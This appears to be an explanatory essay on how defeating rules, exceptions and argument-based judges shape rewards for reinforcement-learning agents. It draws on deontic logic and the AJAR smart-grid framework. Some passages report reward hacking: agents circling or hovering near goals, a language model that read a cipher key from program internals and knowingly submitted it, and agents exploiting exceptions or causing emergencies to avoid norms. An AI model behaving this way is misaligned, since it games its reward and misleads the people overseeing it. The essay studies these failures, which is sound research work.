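# Defeating rules and exceptions for reward-maximising agents

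## Reward-maximising agents and the norms meant to restrain them

A defeating rule cancels an argument, or suspends a norm, when a stated condition holds. An exception is a condition under which a norm does not bind, so acting against the norm is not a violation. Law and everyday morality contain many defeating rules. An ambulance driver on a call may speed, for example, and people get no credit for giving a gift they stole. Researchers in artificial intelligence have started to write such rules for software agents that learn by trial and error. A rule might, for instance, deny an agent praise for giving energy to its neighbours if it had hoarded that energy beforehand.

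Reward-maximising agents are not motivated by law or morals. Training adjusts them to increase a numerical reward, so the effect of a defeating rule on them depends on how it changes that reward.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, shows a bicycle on a short road that leads to a goal. The road has four positions, numbered 1 to 4, and the goal is just past position 4. Each position is a state, and in each state the bicycle has two possible actions, left or right, except at position 1, where it can only go right. An ordinary move brings a reward of −1, so longer rides earn less. The move from position 4 into the goal brings 100 and ends the ride.

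A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of getting from one state to another. On this road every move has only one possible outcome, but in general a move can have several. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, gives an example in which one action leaves the agent where it was 95 per cent of the time and moves it on the other 5 per cent.

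A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards they bring, usually with a discount on later ones. If the rewards are $r_0, r_1, r_2$ and so on, the discounted return is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, riding straight to the goal from position 3 has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return from every state.

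The agent starts without a map of the road, so it has to estimate returns from experience. A common way is to learn a Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing as well as possible from then on. After each move, from $s$ to a new state $s'$ with reward $r$, the Q-learning algorithm corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) := Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

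The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate of the move's value and the old one. The learning rate $\alpha$, also between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference to correct in each update.

Every estimate starts at 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. On its first attempt the bicycle starts from position 4, goes right and receives 100, so $Q(4,\text{right})$ rises to 50. The next attempt starts from position 3. Going right brings only −1, but it leads to a state where the best estimate is now 50, so $Q(3,\text{right})$ becomes 0.5 × (−1 + 0.9 × 50) = 22. In this way, the reward at the goal gradually raises the estimates for positions further back along the road. After enough rides the estimates for "right" settle at 100 on position 4, 89 on position 3, 79.1 on position 2 and about 70.2 on position 1, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value rides home.

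Anything the designer had in mind but left out of $r$ cannot affect the formula's estimates. The formula also passes value back from a reward to any state from which the agent can reach it, whether or not the designer thought that state worth visiting.

### Reward hacking

Suppose the designer finds the learning too slow and adds a bonus of 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move to the right now earns 2 points, and a move to the left still loses 1. A bicycle at position 4 can therefore gain 1 point by rolling back to position 3 and returning, and it can repeat this. Reaching the goal ends the ride, so the bicycle can't earn any more points after that.

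Without discounting, the bicycle earns more by moving back and forth next to the goal forever than by reaching it. With discounting, the better choice depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Each detour adds $-1 + 2\gamma$ points but delays the 100 points for reaching the goal by two moves, which reduces their value by $100(1-\gamma^2)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a detour gains 0.8 points and loses 19, so the bicycle goes straight to the goal. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a detour gains almost 1 point and loses 0.2, so the bicycle keeps taking detours and never reaches the goal.

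This has happened in an actual experiment. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded a simulated agent for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. In the passage that Klassen quotes, they report that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward as written through behaviour its designer did not want. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases into two overlapping groups. In the first, the reward is wrong, as in the bicycle example, and the designer has to revise what earns points. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent skip the challenge, and the designer has to fix the environment.

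Stopping just short of a goal is a recurrent problem, because reaching the goal often brings reward only once, while approaching it can bring reward many times. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with a learned reward function, which tended to give reward when the agent was only close to scoring real points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to cross a ladder to fetch a key, which completes the level and ends the game. The trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

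Language models that act as agents show related behaviour. In *Tmax* (2026), a light check of a model trained by reinforcement learning to work in a computer terminal found two clear attempts at reward hacking. In one, the model was asked to break a cipher but read the secret key from the program's internals, described this as cheating, and submitted the answer anyway. Both attempts failed, scoring 0, but they suggest that a model can correctly describe a rule without then following it.

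An obvious repair is to attach a condition to the bonus. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) did this for an agent that navigates by street imagery. The agent reaches its goal when it is within 100 metres, but from 200 metres inwards it can collect part of the goal reward early, such as half of it at 150 metres. To stop the agent from wandering around the goal to collect these early rewards, the designers gave them only once per location, and only while the distance to the goal was shrinking. This is already a small defeating rule, since being close earns credit unless the agent is no longer getting closer. Even with these conditions, a longer route to the goal could earn slightly more than a shorter one.

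Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give reason to doubt that careful drafting can close every such leak. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, they compare a proxy reward, which the agent trains on, with the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. They call the proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Across all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), and setting aside pairs of rewards that rank every policy alike, a proxy is unhackable only when one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance. The result covers every policy an agent could in principle follow, and a given training run may never come near the harmful ones. Still, a designer cannot in general count on a rough proxy being safe to maximise.

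### Obligations, prohibitions and what counts as theft

Another approach is to state some requirements as norms, separate from the task reward. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, $Op$ means "$p$ is obligatory", and prohibition and permission can be defined from it. A prohibition is an obligation to the contrary, $Fp = O\neg p$, and a permission is the absence of a prohibition, $Pp = \neg O\neg p$ (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017, *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*). Most norms also have a condition. Alcaraz trains a taxi under the norm $F(\text{stop} \mid \text{on road})$, which forbids it to stop on the road but not elsewhere.

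Regulative norms oblige, forbid or permit behaviour. Constitutive norms, also known as counts-as norms, determine what an event amounts to. In Alcaraz's example, someone takes an item from a shop and leaves without paying. This is a brute fact, which a camera could record. It is an institutional fact that the person stole the item, because a constitutive norm makes leaving with an unpaid item count as stealing. The constitutive norm can be limited to a context, so the same act does not count as stealing if the person manages the store. The prohibition on theft applies only once a constitutive norm has established that a theft took place.

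A software agent's sensors or simulator supply low-level labels such as "holding item", "unpaid" and "outside", and some program has to infer "theft" from these before it can report a violation. The designer can choose where to put an exception, and that choice affects how much the exception permits. One option is to exempt managers from the prohibition on theft. Another is to add a counts-as clause saying that a manager who walks out with the stock is not stealing. Both excuse the manager in this example, but the exemption would also allow a manager to pick customers' pockets, whereas the counts-as clause excuses only the kind of act it describes.

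Pigozzi and van der Torre call a multiagent system, in which several agents act in a shared environment, normative when it represents its norms explicitly and the agents can decide whether to follow them. The normative system also specifies how far the agents may change the norms. A penalty in a reward function is not an explicit norm. It may keep an agent away from an act, but nobody can look up the rule, dispute it or attach an exception to it. Designers who want explicit norms and a learning agent therefore often add a judge, a separate program that evaluates the agent's behaviour by stated rules and sends it a reward or a violation signal. An agent that runs on a Q-function can count as deciding whether to follow a norm as long as the forbidden action stays on the list of actions it compares.

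### Why leave a norm breakable at all?

The alternative is to remove the forbidden action from the agent's options. A taxi with a speed limiter set to 50 km/h, for example, cannot go faster than that. Researchers call a system that relies on such hard constraints regimented. Regimentation suits an agent that maximises reward because no reward, however large, can make it take an action that is unavailable. For a machine in a closed cell with a known list of dangers, a weaker constraint seems to have no advantage.

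Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that constraints can cover every desirable and undesirable situation only in small, controlled environments. In other environments, the responsible act is sometimes a forbidden one. Their examples include a robot guide dog whose user orders it forward on a green light while a car is running the red. Alcaraz mentions an autonomous car that must not cross a solid line and finds an obstacle in its lane, and another that must keep off the pavement while a fire truck behind it needs to pass. If the forbidden action is removed from each car's options, both cars stay where they are.

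Another difficulty is that norms often forbid outcomes, while a designer can only remove actions. In an uncertain environment, the same action may lead to a permitted outcome or a forbidden one. Removing every action that might break a norm can leave the agent with no options, and certainly will if two norms conflict. If the agent can break norms, it can at least choose the less serious breach.

Slavkovik and colleagues also argue that once a shared environment is digital, it becomes tempting to make it impossible for people to break the rules. This can take away basic rights, and it hides the disobedience that would have shown a norm to be bad. The concern about rights does not transfer easily to machines; Alcaraz holds that artificial agents have no rights and should behave ideally rather than just permissibly. The argument from unforeseen cases does transfer, though Slavkovik and colleagues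 base it on conceptual analysis and ran no experiment.

Norms that an agent can break need exceptions, as two of the paper's examples show. In one, a driverless taxi speeds through a 50 km/h zone on an empty road to arrive sooner. In the other, a taxi does the same with a passenger in a medical emergency. If arriving early earns the taxi 5 points on either trip and the fine for speeding is 10 points, it learns to keep to the limit on both, and the patient waits. If the fine is 2 points, it learns to speed on both. No single fine makes the taxi speed only in the emergency, because its reward doesn't take the patient into account. The designer has to add an exception, so that speeding is fined 10 points unless there is an emergency on board.

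There are two ways to classify such a case. For Alcaraz, the speeding taxi with the patient fails to comply with the norm but does not violate it, because a norm can be violated only if it applies and no exception defeats it. Slavkovik and colleagues record the breach but waive the sanction. The two approaches are equivalent for an agent that learns only from the fine, since the fine is 0 points in both. Anyone who later wants to know how often the taxi sped, and why, will prefer the second approach because it keeps a record.

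The exception also changes the rewards available to the taxi. Under a fine of 10 points, a trip with an emergency on board is now worth 5 points more than a trip without one, and Q-learning credits that difference to actions that make such trips more likely. If the taxi can choose its passengers, it will learn to favour sick passengers. If it can cause an emergency, nothing in the update formula discourages it from doing so, and the exception becomes a way around the norm, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. It is therefore an open question whether a rule that cancels credit or suspends a norm can restrain an agent that seeks only reward, and how such an agent will use the exceptions its designers give it.

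## How one rule defeats another

A program must work out whether an exception applies before the exception can change an agent's reward. A simple list of exceptions is rarely enough, because exceptions often have exceptions of their own. Classical logic handles this badly because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added. If all birds fly and Tweety is a bird, then Tweety flies. Adding that Tweety is a penguin, and that penguins cannot fly, produces a contradiction but doesn't remove the original conclusion. Defeasible reasoning treats "birds fly" as a rule that holds unless something defeats it, so a reasoner can withdraw a conclusion in light of new information.

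### Rebutting and undercutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting an argument from undercutting it. Rebutting an argument means giving a reason for the opposite conclusion, while undercutting it means showing that its reason does not support its conclusion in this case.

Suppose a judge argues that an agent acted generously because it gave energy to a neighbour. Someone could rebut this by pointing out that the agent refused a second neighbour who needed the energy more. The judge then has reasons on both sides and needs a way to weigh them. Someone could instead undercut the argument by pointing out that the agent had hoarded the energy beforehand. The gift then no longer shows generosity, but it doesn't show meanness either, so the agent loses its praise without being blamed. A designer who also wants to penalise hoarding has to add a separate con-argument.

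Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, note that an explicit permission may either rebut the conclusion of a norm that forbids an act or undercut the argument that leads to that conclusion.

### Defeasible logic

Defeasible logic is a formal system for such rules. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a version that covers obligations. A strict rule, $x \rightarrow y$, means that $y$ always holds when $x$ does. A defeasible rule, $x \Rightarrow y$, means that $y$ holds when $x$ does unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defeater, $x \leadsto y$, can stop a defeasible rule from establishing $\neg y$, but it cannot establish $y$ itself. The subscript $O$ marks rules about what an agent ought to do, so $q \Rightarrow_O \neg p$ forbids $p$ when $q$ holds. The subscript $C$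 marks constitutive rules, which define what counts as what.

Rules can also conflict, as in an example from Governatori and colleagues:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_1 &: \text{park, vehicle} \Rightarrow_O \neg\text{enter} \\
r_2 &: \text{park, emergency} \Rightarrow_O \text{enter}
\end{aligned}
$$

When an ambulance on an emergency call reaches the park gate, rule $r_1$ requires it to stay out and rule $r_2$ requires it to enter. If neither rule is ranked above the other, the logic derives neither duty. A superiority relation settles such conflicts by ranking the rules. If $r_2 > r_1$, the ambulance must enter.

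Often the designer wants a weaker rule that lets the driver enter without requiring it. Replacing $r_2$ with a defeater does this, since a defeater blocks the ban without establishing anything in its place. Governatori and colleagues call the result a strong permission, because an explicit rule grants it. An act is weakly permitted if the system contains no provable ban on it. Adding a ban therefore removes a weak permission, whereas a strong permission can keep a later ban from applying.

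Neufeld's example of a red light shows how the pieces fit together. Drivers may not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe, and moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. With one more rule, which presumes that a right turn is safe, this becomes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
r_1 &: \text{red} \Rightarrow_O \neg\text{proceed} \\
r_2 &: \text{red, right turn, safe} \leadsto_O \text{proceed} \\
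r_3 &: \text{right turn} \Rightarrow_C \text{safe} \\
r_4 &: \text{object within 1 m} \rightarrow_C \neg\text{safe}
\end{aligned}
$$

Take a car that is turning right at a red light with nothing near it. The derivation runs as follows.

1. The facts are "red" and "right turn".
2. Rule $r_3$ applies and nothing opposes it, so "safe" is defeasibly provable, written $+\partial_C\,\text{safe}$.
3. Rule $r_1$ applies and supports a ban on proceeding.
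4. The defeater $r_2$ also applies, and no one has ranked $r_1$ above it. The ban is therefore not provable, written $-\partial_O\,\neg\text{proceed}$.
5. Only a defeater favours proceeding, so there is no duty to proceed either: $-\partial_O\,\text{proceed}$.

The car may turn or wait. If a cyclist now comes within a metre, the strict rule $r_4$ definitively proves $\neg\text{safe}$, written $+\Delta_C\,\neg\text{safe}$. The presumption in $r_3$ then fails, so one of the conditions of $r_2$ no longer holds, and no applicable rule defeats $r_1$. The ban therefore applies again, although no rule mentions cyclists and red lights together.

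Neufeld points out that a theorem prover can compute all such conclusions in time proportional to the size of the rule set. This speed matters if a program has to repeat the computation after every move of a learning agent.

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) lists three maxims that designers of multiagent systems commonly borrow from law to set the superiority relation: prefer the more specific norm, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. If your sister said weeks ago "Do not help me cook" and now says "Help me cook these vegetables", the new request is both more specific and more recent, so you should help with the vegetables.

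The maxims can also disagree, as when an old exception is specific and a new ban is general. In the calculus of Olson and colleagues, only a norm stated at the same time or later can defeat another, so the new ban defeats the old exception. This is sensible for a sister who has changed her mind, but less so for a legislator who passes a general speed limit without intending to end an existing exemption for ambulances.

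Some norms only appear to conflict, so no maxim is needed to decide between them. A prohibition extends to every more specific act, so a ban on cooking is also a ban on cooking vegetables. Obligations do not extend in this way, so someone who must cook on Monday can do so without cooking vegetables. A norm that makes cooking vegetables optional is therefore consistent with the obligation. Olson and colleagues conclude that designers who apply the specificity maxim here are resolving a conflict that does not exist.

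### Argument graphs

An argument graph records only which argument attacks which, leaving out the inner structure of rules. Phan Minh Dung introduced this approach in 1995, and Alcaraz builds his judge on it. A graph is a pair $\langle Args, \mathcal{R} \rangle$, where $Args$ is a set of arguments and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of attacks between them. When two arguments rebut each other, each attacks the other. An undercutting argument attacks its target without being attacked in return.

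Dung asked which arguments a reasonable person can accept together. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks itself or another member. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set if the set defends it, meaning that for every attacker of the argument, some member of the set attacks that attacker. The grounded extension is the smallest conflict-free set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.

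We find it by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding the arguments they defend, and repeating until nothing changes. Alcaraz gives a graph with four arguments, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Argument $b$ attacks $a$, $c$ attacks $b$, and $d$ attacks both $a$ and $c$.

Nothing attacks $d$, so it belongs to the grounded extension. This rules out $a$ and $c$, which $d$ attacks. The only attacker of $b$ is $c$, so $d$ defends $b$ by attacking $c$, and $b$ also belongs to the extension. No other argument qualifies, so the grounded extension is $\{b, d\}$. Argument $b$ is reinstated because $d$ defeats $c$, which had defeated $b$.

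The word "smallest" in the definition matters when arguments attack each other. If $x$ and $y$ attack each other, then $\{x\}$, $\{y\}$ and the empty set each contain exactly the arguments they defend. The empty set is the smallest, so it is the grounded extension, and neither argument is accepted. Defeasible logic likewise draws neither conclusion when two rules conflict and neither has priority.

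### The status of a norm

Alcaraz applies this to norms by treating each norm as an argument and its exceptions as attackers. A prohibition $F(p \mid q)$ forbids $p$ when $q$ holds, and $e$ is an exception to it. The judge's knowledge base, $KB$, consists of the facts the judge has and whatever follows from them, and $KB \models q$ means that $q$ follows from $KB$.

- The norm is activated if $KB \models q$. Otherwise it has no bearing on the case.
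- It is defeated if it is activated and $KB \models e$.
- The agent complies with it by not doing $p$, whether or not an exception applies.
- The agent violates it if $KB \models q$, $KB \models p$ and $KB \not\models e$.

Under the last clause, an exception applies only if $e$ follows from the knowledge base. If a speeding taxi's sensors fail to register that its passenger is ill, $e$ does not follow, and the taxi has committed a violation.

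A norm that comes with a permission can be read in two ways. On what Alcaraz calls the prima facie reading, the obligation stays in place, and acting against it counts as one violation even when the permission applies. Alcaraz instead follows the computer scientists Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, who treat the permission as an exception and count no violation. The choice of reading changes the target for an agent that learns from a violation count.

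Alcaraz's main example is the norm that forbids stopping on the road. Taxis need to let passengers in and out, so the argument "the vehicle is a taxi" attacks the norm. Three arguments attack the taxi argument: that the taxi is off duty, that a car park within 40 metres has at least ten free spaces, and that the road is high-speed. In each situation, the judge keeps only the arguments whose conditions hold and computes the grounded extension of what remains.

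| Situation | Arguments present | Grounded extension | Norm | If the taxi stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On duty, ordinary street, no parking nearby | norm, taxi | taxi | activated and defeated | non-compliance, no violation |
| On duty, city street, almost empty car park nearby | norm, taxi, parking | parking, norm | activated, reinstated | violation |
| Off duty, high-speed road, no parking nearby | norm, taxi, off duty, high-speed road | off duty, high-speed road, norm | activated, reinstated | violation |

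In Alcaraz's car park example, an on-duty taxi stops on a city road because a customer has asked it to. The car park defeats the taxi's exemption and so reinstates the norm against stopping, and the judge sends the agent a violation signal of −1. In the high-speed road example, the exemption is defeated both by the type of road and by the taxi being off duty. Either would be enough, so the taxi still could not stop there if it came back on duty. The norm applies only on the road, so it is never activated for a taxi that stops inside the car park.

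The graph permits more than the reason for the exemption justifies. Taxis are exempt because passengers get in and out of them, but the argument that defeats the norm requires only that the vehicle is a taxi. An on-duty taxi could stand empty on an ordinary street for an hour without committing a violation, as long as there is no parking nearby.

Alcaraz's judge combines arguments from several stakeholders, such as the taxi company and the police, so it also has to handle ties. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders determines which attack to drop. If the norm is still undecided, the judge counts it as rejected and records no violation. A stalemate between a norm and an exception therefore suspends the norm, even though an exception that nobody can establish leaves it in force.

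### Exceptions and second-best duties

Some rules look like exceptions but have the opposite effect on the violation count. A contrary-to-duty rule states what an agent must do once it has violated another norm. The standard example is a set of regulations for holiday cottages, devised by Prakken and Sergot:

1. There must be no fence.
2. If there is a fence, it must be white.
3. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence.

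The seaside rule is an exception to the ban on fences, so an owner by the sea who builds a fence has done nothing wrong. The rule that fences must be white is a contrary-to-duty rule, which sets a second-best duty for owners who violate the ban. An inland owner who builds a white fence meets that duty but has still committed one violation, while an inland owner who builds a brown fence has committed two.

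*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) explains what goes wrong if a designer confuses an exception with a rule that applies once another rule has been broken. Suppose fences are banned, but any fence built despite the ban must be white. Writing the second rule as an exception would turn it into "there may be a fence if it is white", and the ban would no longer cover white fences. An agent that wanted a fence and was learning to avoid violations would then build a white one.

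Standard deontic logic, the oldest formal system for obligations, cannot express the regulations properly. In that logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the ban on fences. Hatschka and colleagues instead used answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which rules can have exceptions and priorities. They had to attach the seaside exception to the colour rule as well as to the ban. Otherwise, a seaside owner would be allowed a fence but would break the colour rule if it were brown.

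There is a test that separates the two kinds of rule. Parent, in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, lets one obligation override another only under three conditions:

- the two demand incompatible things;
- the overriding obligation has the more specific condition;
- that condition is compatible with obeying the overridden obligation.

The last requirement excludes contrary-to-duty rules. "Do not kill, but if you kill, do it gently" does not make gentle killing an exception, because nobody can kill and also obey the ban on killing. In the cottage example, the rule for cottages by the sea meets this requirement because a cottage can be by the sea and have no fence. The rule for cottages with a fence fails it because any cottage it applies to already breaks the ban on fences.

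Statutes often contain both an exception and a second-best duty in the same section. Governatori and colleagues cite Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009, which forbids credit activities without a licence and sets a civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units. Holding a licence works as an exception to the ban, and the penalty is a second-best duty that applies when someone breaks it.

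How a designer writes down second-best duties can change the count even when the behaviour is the same. Governatori and colleagues describe a contract under which a customer must pay an invoice within 7 days, or else pay 5 per cent interest, or else 10 per cent. One customer misses the deadline, doesn't pay the 5 per cent, and finally pays in full with 10 per cent. If the contract consists of three separate rules, the customer has violated two of them. The logic also allows a single rule with a chain of fallbacks:

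$$
\text{invoice} \Rightarrow_O \text{pay in 7 days} \otimes \text{pay 5\% interest} \otimes \text{pay 10\% interest}
$$

Here the symbol $\otimes$ means that the next duty takes over if the agent fails the one before. On this version the customer has complied with the contract, though to a lower degree than by paying on time. Governatori and colleagues prefer the chain because it fits the legal view of such contracts. The chain is risky for a judge that only counts violations, since paying late would then be rated the same as paying on time, and only the interest would discourage it. The problem is worse with a serious offence, because an unlicensed lender who pays the civil penalty would also count as compliant.

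### Where exceptions come from

In the approaches so far, someone has to write down every exception, as a defeater, an attack or a ranking between rules. Another tradition in deontic logic starts from preferences over outcomes, ranking possible worlds from better to worse. It says that $B$ is obligatory given $A$ if $B$ is true in all the best worlds where $A$ is true. Exceptions then follow from the ranking and don't have to be written separately. Stopping on the road can be wrong in general but right when a passenger is ill, because the best worlds where a passenger is ill can differ from the best worlds overall. This approach is closer to how a reward-maximising agent works, because a reward function ranks outcomes and contains no separate list of norms.

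The philosopher John Horty has argued since the 1990s that such a ranking is inadequate. His example uses three rules of table manners: you ought not to eat with your fingers, you ought to put your napkin on your lap, and if you are served asparagus, you ought to eat it with your fingers. When asparagus is served, the napkin rule should still apply, but the rule against eating with your fingers should not. A logic that always carries general duties over to specific situations would wrongly keep the rule against fingers, while one that never does so would wrongly drop the napkin rule. The logic should instead carry duties over by default, unless a more specific rule overrides them. Classical preference-based systems cannot do this because they cannot withdraw a conclusion once they have drawn it.

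Horty's other objection is more fundamental. Suppose that one of the best worlds overall includes asparagus. Then nobody in it eats with their fingers. But it must also be among the best of the worlds with asparagus, and in those, people do eat with their fingers. This is a contradiction, so none of the best worlds includes asparagus, and you ought not to be served it. The ranking thus forbids an exception merely because it is an exception, which Parent calls the fallacy of the prohibited exception. An agent that maximised such a ranking would avoid being served asparagus.

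An earlier repair, by James Delgrande in 2020, avoids this conclusion but leads to another, that the general duty not to eat with one's fingers disappears altogether, even when there is no asparagus on the table. Logicians call this drowning. It makes violations impossible to detect, because the logic no longer contains the duty that was breached.

Parent's own 2026 reply ranks worlds in two ways, by how good they are and by how normal they are. In the ranking by goodness, a general duty does not count as violated where a more specific duty overrides it, so eating asparagus with your fingers is as good as eating something else with a fork, and being served asparagus is no longer a fault. Whether a duty holds depends only on how the most normal worlds in which the agent meets it compare with the most normal worlds in which the agent fails it. Being served asparagus is unusual, so it does not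 affect the general rule against eating with your fingers, which survives. Parent also proves that the napkin rule carries over.

Parent's approach answers Horty's objections to the classical ranking, but it also supports much of his case for explicit rules. Parent computes both rankings from lists of stated duties and stated normal conditions, and one duty overrides another because its written condition is more specific. Parent also shows that, without statements about normality, the system can be translated into an established rule-based logic. The translation adds to each duty the condition that none of its exceptions applies, which is the "unless" clause a designer of explicit rules would write.

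The guarantee against drowning also holds only if the designer states, for every overriding duty, that the situation it covers is not the normal one. This is easy in the asparagus example but harder for an exception that applies most of the time, such as the exemption for taxis when the agent is a taxi. Parent's results are proofs about a logic, and the paper includes no agent trained on the rankings.

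Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019), in *Representing Norms with Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, trace exceptions to values instead. They start with Aesop's fable of the ant, who works all summer, and the grasshopper, who plays and has no food in winter. A community that values survival above play adopts the norm that everyone must work in the summer, and a second norm that nobody feeds those who did not. It then has reason to exempt people who are too young, old or ill to work. If there is enough surplus food, it may also exempt police officers, priests or bards. The surplus cannot feed everyone, so who gets it depends on the community's values. For example, an austere society will define incapacity narrowly, and an individualistic one may not exempt bards.

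In this account, the community applies its values when it makes the norm. Once the norm exists, it replaces the arguments that led to it, and citizens are expected to follow it without reopening the debate. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore explain why one society has exceptions that another lacks, but a judge that applies the norms still needs the exceptions stated explicitly.

Unlike Alcaraz, they represent those exceptions in graphs where an argument can attack an attack. The norm attacks the forbidden action, and the exception attacks that attack, which is literally undercutting and leaves the norm itself untouched. In Alcaraz's graph, the exception attacks the norm, which drops out of the grounded extension. The violation count is the same in both.

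One test of the idea uses a line of American court cases about searching cars. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, so it attacks the argument for searching a car to enforce the law. A warrant blocks that attack. Since *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the fact that a car can leave the jurisdiction before the police obtain a warrant has also blocked it. If the police had time to obtain one, that counts against this exception. But people on public roads have a lower expectation of privacy in their cars, which blocks this objection unless the car is on private land, as in *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971). The graph represents all these layers, and the Amendment remains in force throughout.

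However, the framework records a court's decisions and does not determine where the next layer should go. In *California v. Carney* (1985), the judges disagreed about whether the inside of a motor home is private in the way that luggage is. Bench-Capon and Modgil leave the comparison with luggage out of their graph because the majority rejected it. If the vote had gone the other way, they could have included it just as easily.

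An exception of this kind removes the obligation to act one way without requiring the agent to act the other way. When the automobile exception applies, the police may still apply for a warrant. Bench-Capon and Modgil expect that they usually won't, because officers are then free to follow their own preferences and prefer to search without one. A reward-maximising agent whose norm has been suspended is in a similar position, except that its preferences come from the reward its designer wrote.

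## Cancelling praise: judges that compute the reward

Designers can also let judges compute that reward, so that defeating an argument changes what the agent receives. *AJAR* (2023), by Alcaraz, Olivier Boissier, Rémy Chaput and Christopher Leturc, presents an argumentation-based framework of judging agents for ethical reinforcement learning that works this way. Chaput's doctoral thesis, *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system* (2022), gives a longer account in the chapter *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*.

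The agents learn in a simulated smart grid, a network in which buildings share a limited amount of electricity. Each agent acts for one household, office or school. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) describes a version in which each agent observes 11 numbers, including the hour, the available energy and the level of its own battery, and then chooses six quantities: how much energy to consume from the grid, consume from its battery, store, give away, buy and sell. Each choice is a number between 0 and 1, which is multiplied by a range that depends on the building. A household's range is 2,500 watt-hours, so a storage setting of 0.8 means storing 2,000.

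Nobody can work out the best settings for every situation in advance. Chaput's premise is that people can still judge an action once they see it, and can write down their reasons. AJAR has a separate judge for each of four values:

- security of supply, which favours meeting the building's own need for energy (its "comfort");
- affordability, which favours not paying too much;
- inclusiveness, which favours similar comfort for everyone;
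- environmental sustainability, which discourages trading with the national grid.

### From the state to a number

After every step, each judge evaluates each agent as follows.

1. The judge receives the state of the whole grid, including every agent's action and some ready-made comparisons, such as how far this agent's consumption exceeds the average.
2. It switches each argument on or off. If the agent consumed 27 per cent more than average, "10 per cent over" and "20 per cent over" are on, and "30 per cent over" is off. An argument that is off drops out of the graph along with its attacks.
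3. It computes the grounded extension of the remaining graph.
4. It counts the pro-arguments and con-arguments in the extension. Neutral arguments do not count, but they can attack the others.
5. A judgement function turns the two counts into a number.

An aggregation function then combines the four judges' numbers into one reward, which the agent uses to update its Q-values. A grid with 101 agents requires computing 404 grounded extensions per step, so speed matters. AJAR uses an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of arguments and attacks.

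An appendix to Chaput's thesis works through an example on the affordability graph. An agent has bought a lot of energy, which has given it good comfort, and its payoff is still positive. The arguments about its large purchases are active, but "good comfort" and "positive payoff" attack and defeat them. On this graph, buying a lot is acceptable if it brings comfort or leaves the agent in profit. Other arguments, about taking too much from the grid, attack "good comfort", so an agent that over-consumes cannot use its comfort as an excuse. This agent did not over-consume, so those arguments are inactive and its comfort still excuses the purchases.

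The four surviving arguments are "average comfort", "good comfort", "positive payoff" and "bias". They include two of the graph's three pro-arguments and none of its con-arguments. The third pro-argument, "not buy energy", is inactive.

### The hoarding example

Suppose an agent learns to store a large amount of energy at one step and give it away at the next. The judge praises the gift as generous, although the agent created the surplus by hoarding. If the hoarding is a problem, for example because neighbours go short in the meantime, the praise rewards the wrong behaviour.

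Chaput proposes adding an argument, "hoarded at the previous step", which is on whenever the agent stored a lot at the step before. It attacks the pro-argument "gave energy". There are three cases:

- The agent gives without having hoarded. Only "gave energy" is on, and it survives.
- The agent hoards and then gives. Both arguments are on, and nothing attacks the one about hoarding, so it defeats "gave energy".
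- The agent hoards and gives nothing. Only the argument about hoarding is on, and it has nothing to attack.

The new argument is neutral, so it does not lower the reward for hoarding in the third case.

The designer can also reinstate the praise. In another of Chaput's examples, the first argument is that an agent "did not consume too much". A second argument, that it "consumed more than the average of all agents", attacks the first. A third, that the agent had been short of energy for several steps, attacks the second and so restores the first. A similar argument could excuse an agent that had a good reason to fill its battery before it gave.

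Adding the hoarding rule to the actual graphs takes more work than the example suggests, because AJAR's state covers only the current action and its consequences, and the judge also needs a record of what the agent stored before. Chaput mentions logging past actions as a possible extension, which would allow arguments about behaviour over several steps. According to the software's documentation, *ajar.judging_agent.JudgingAgent*, a judge accepts a description of the situation in any format, so a designer could include what the agent stored in the previous step.

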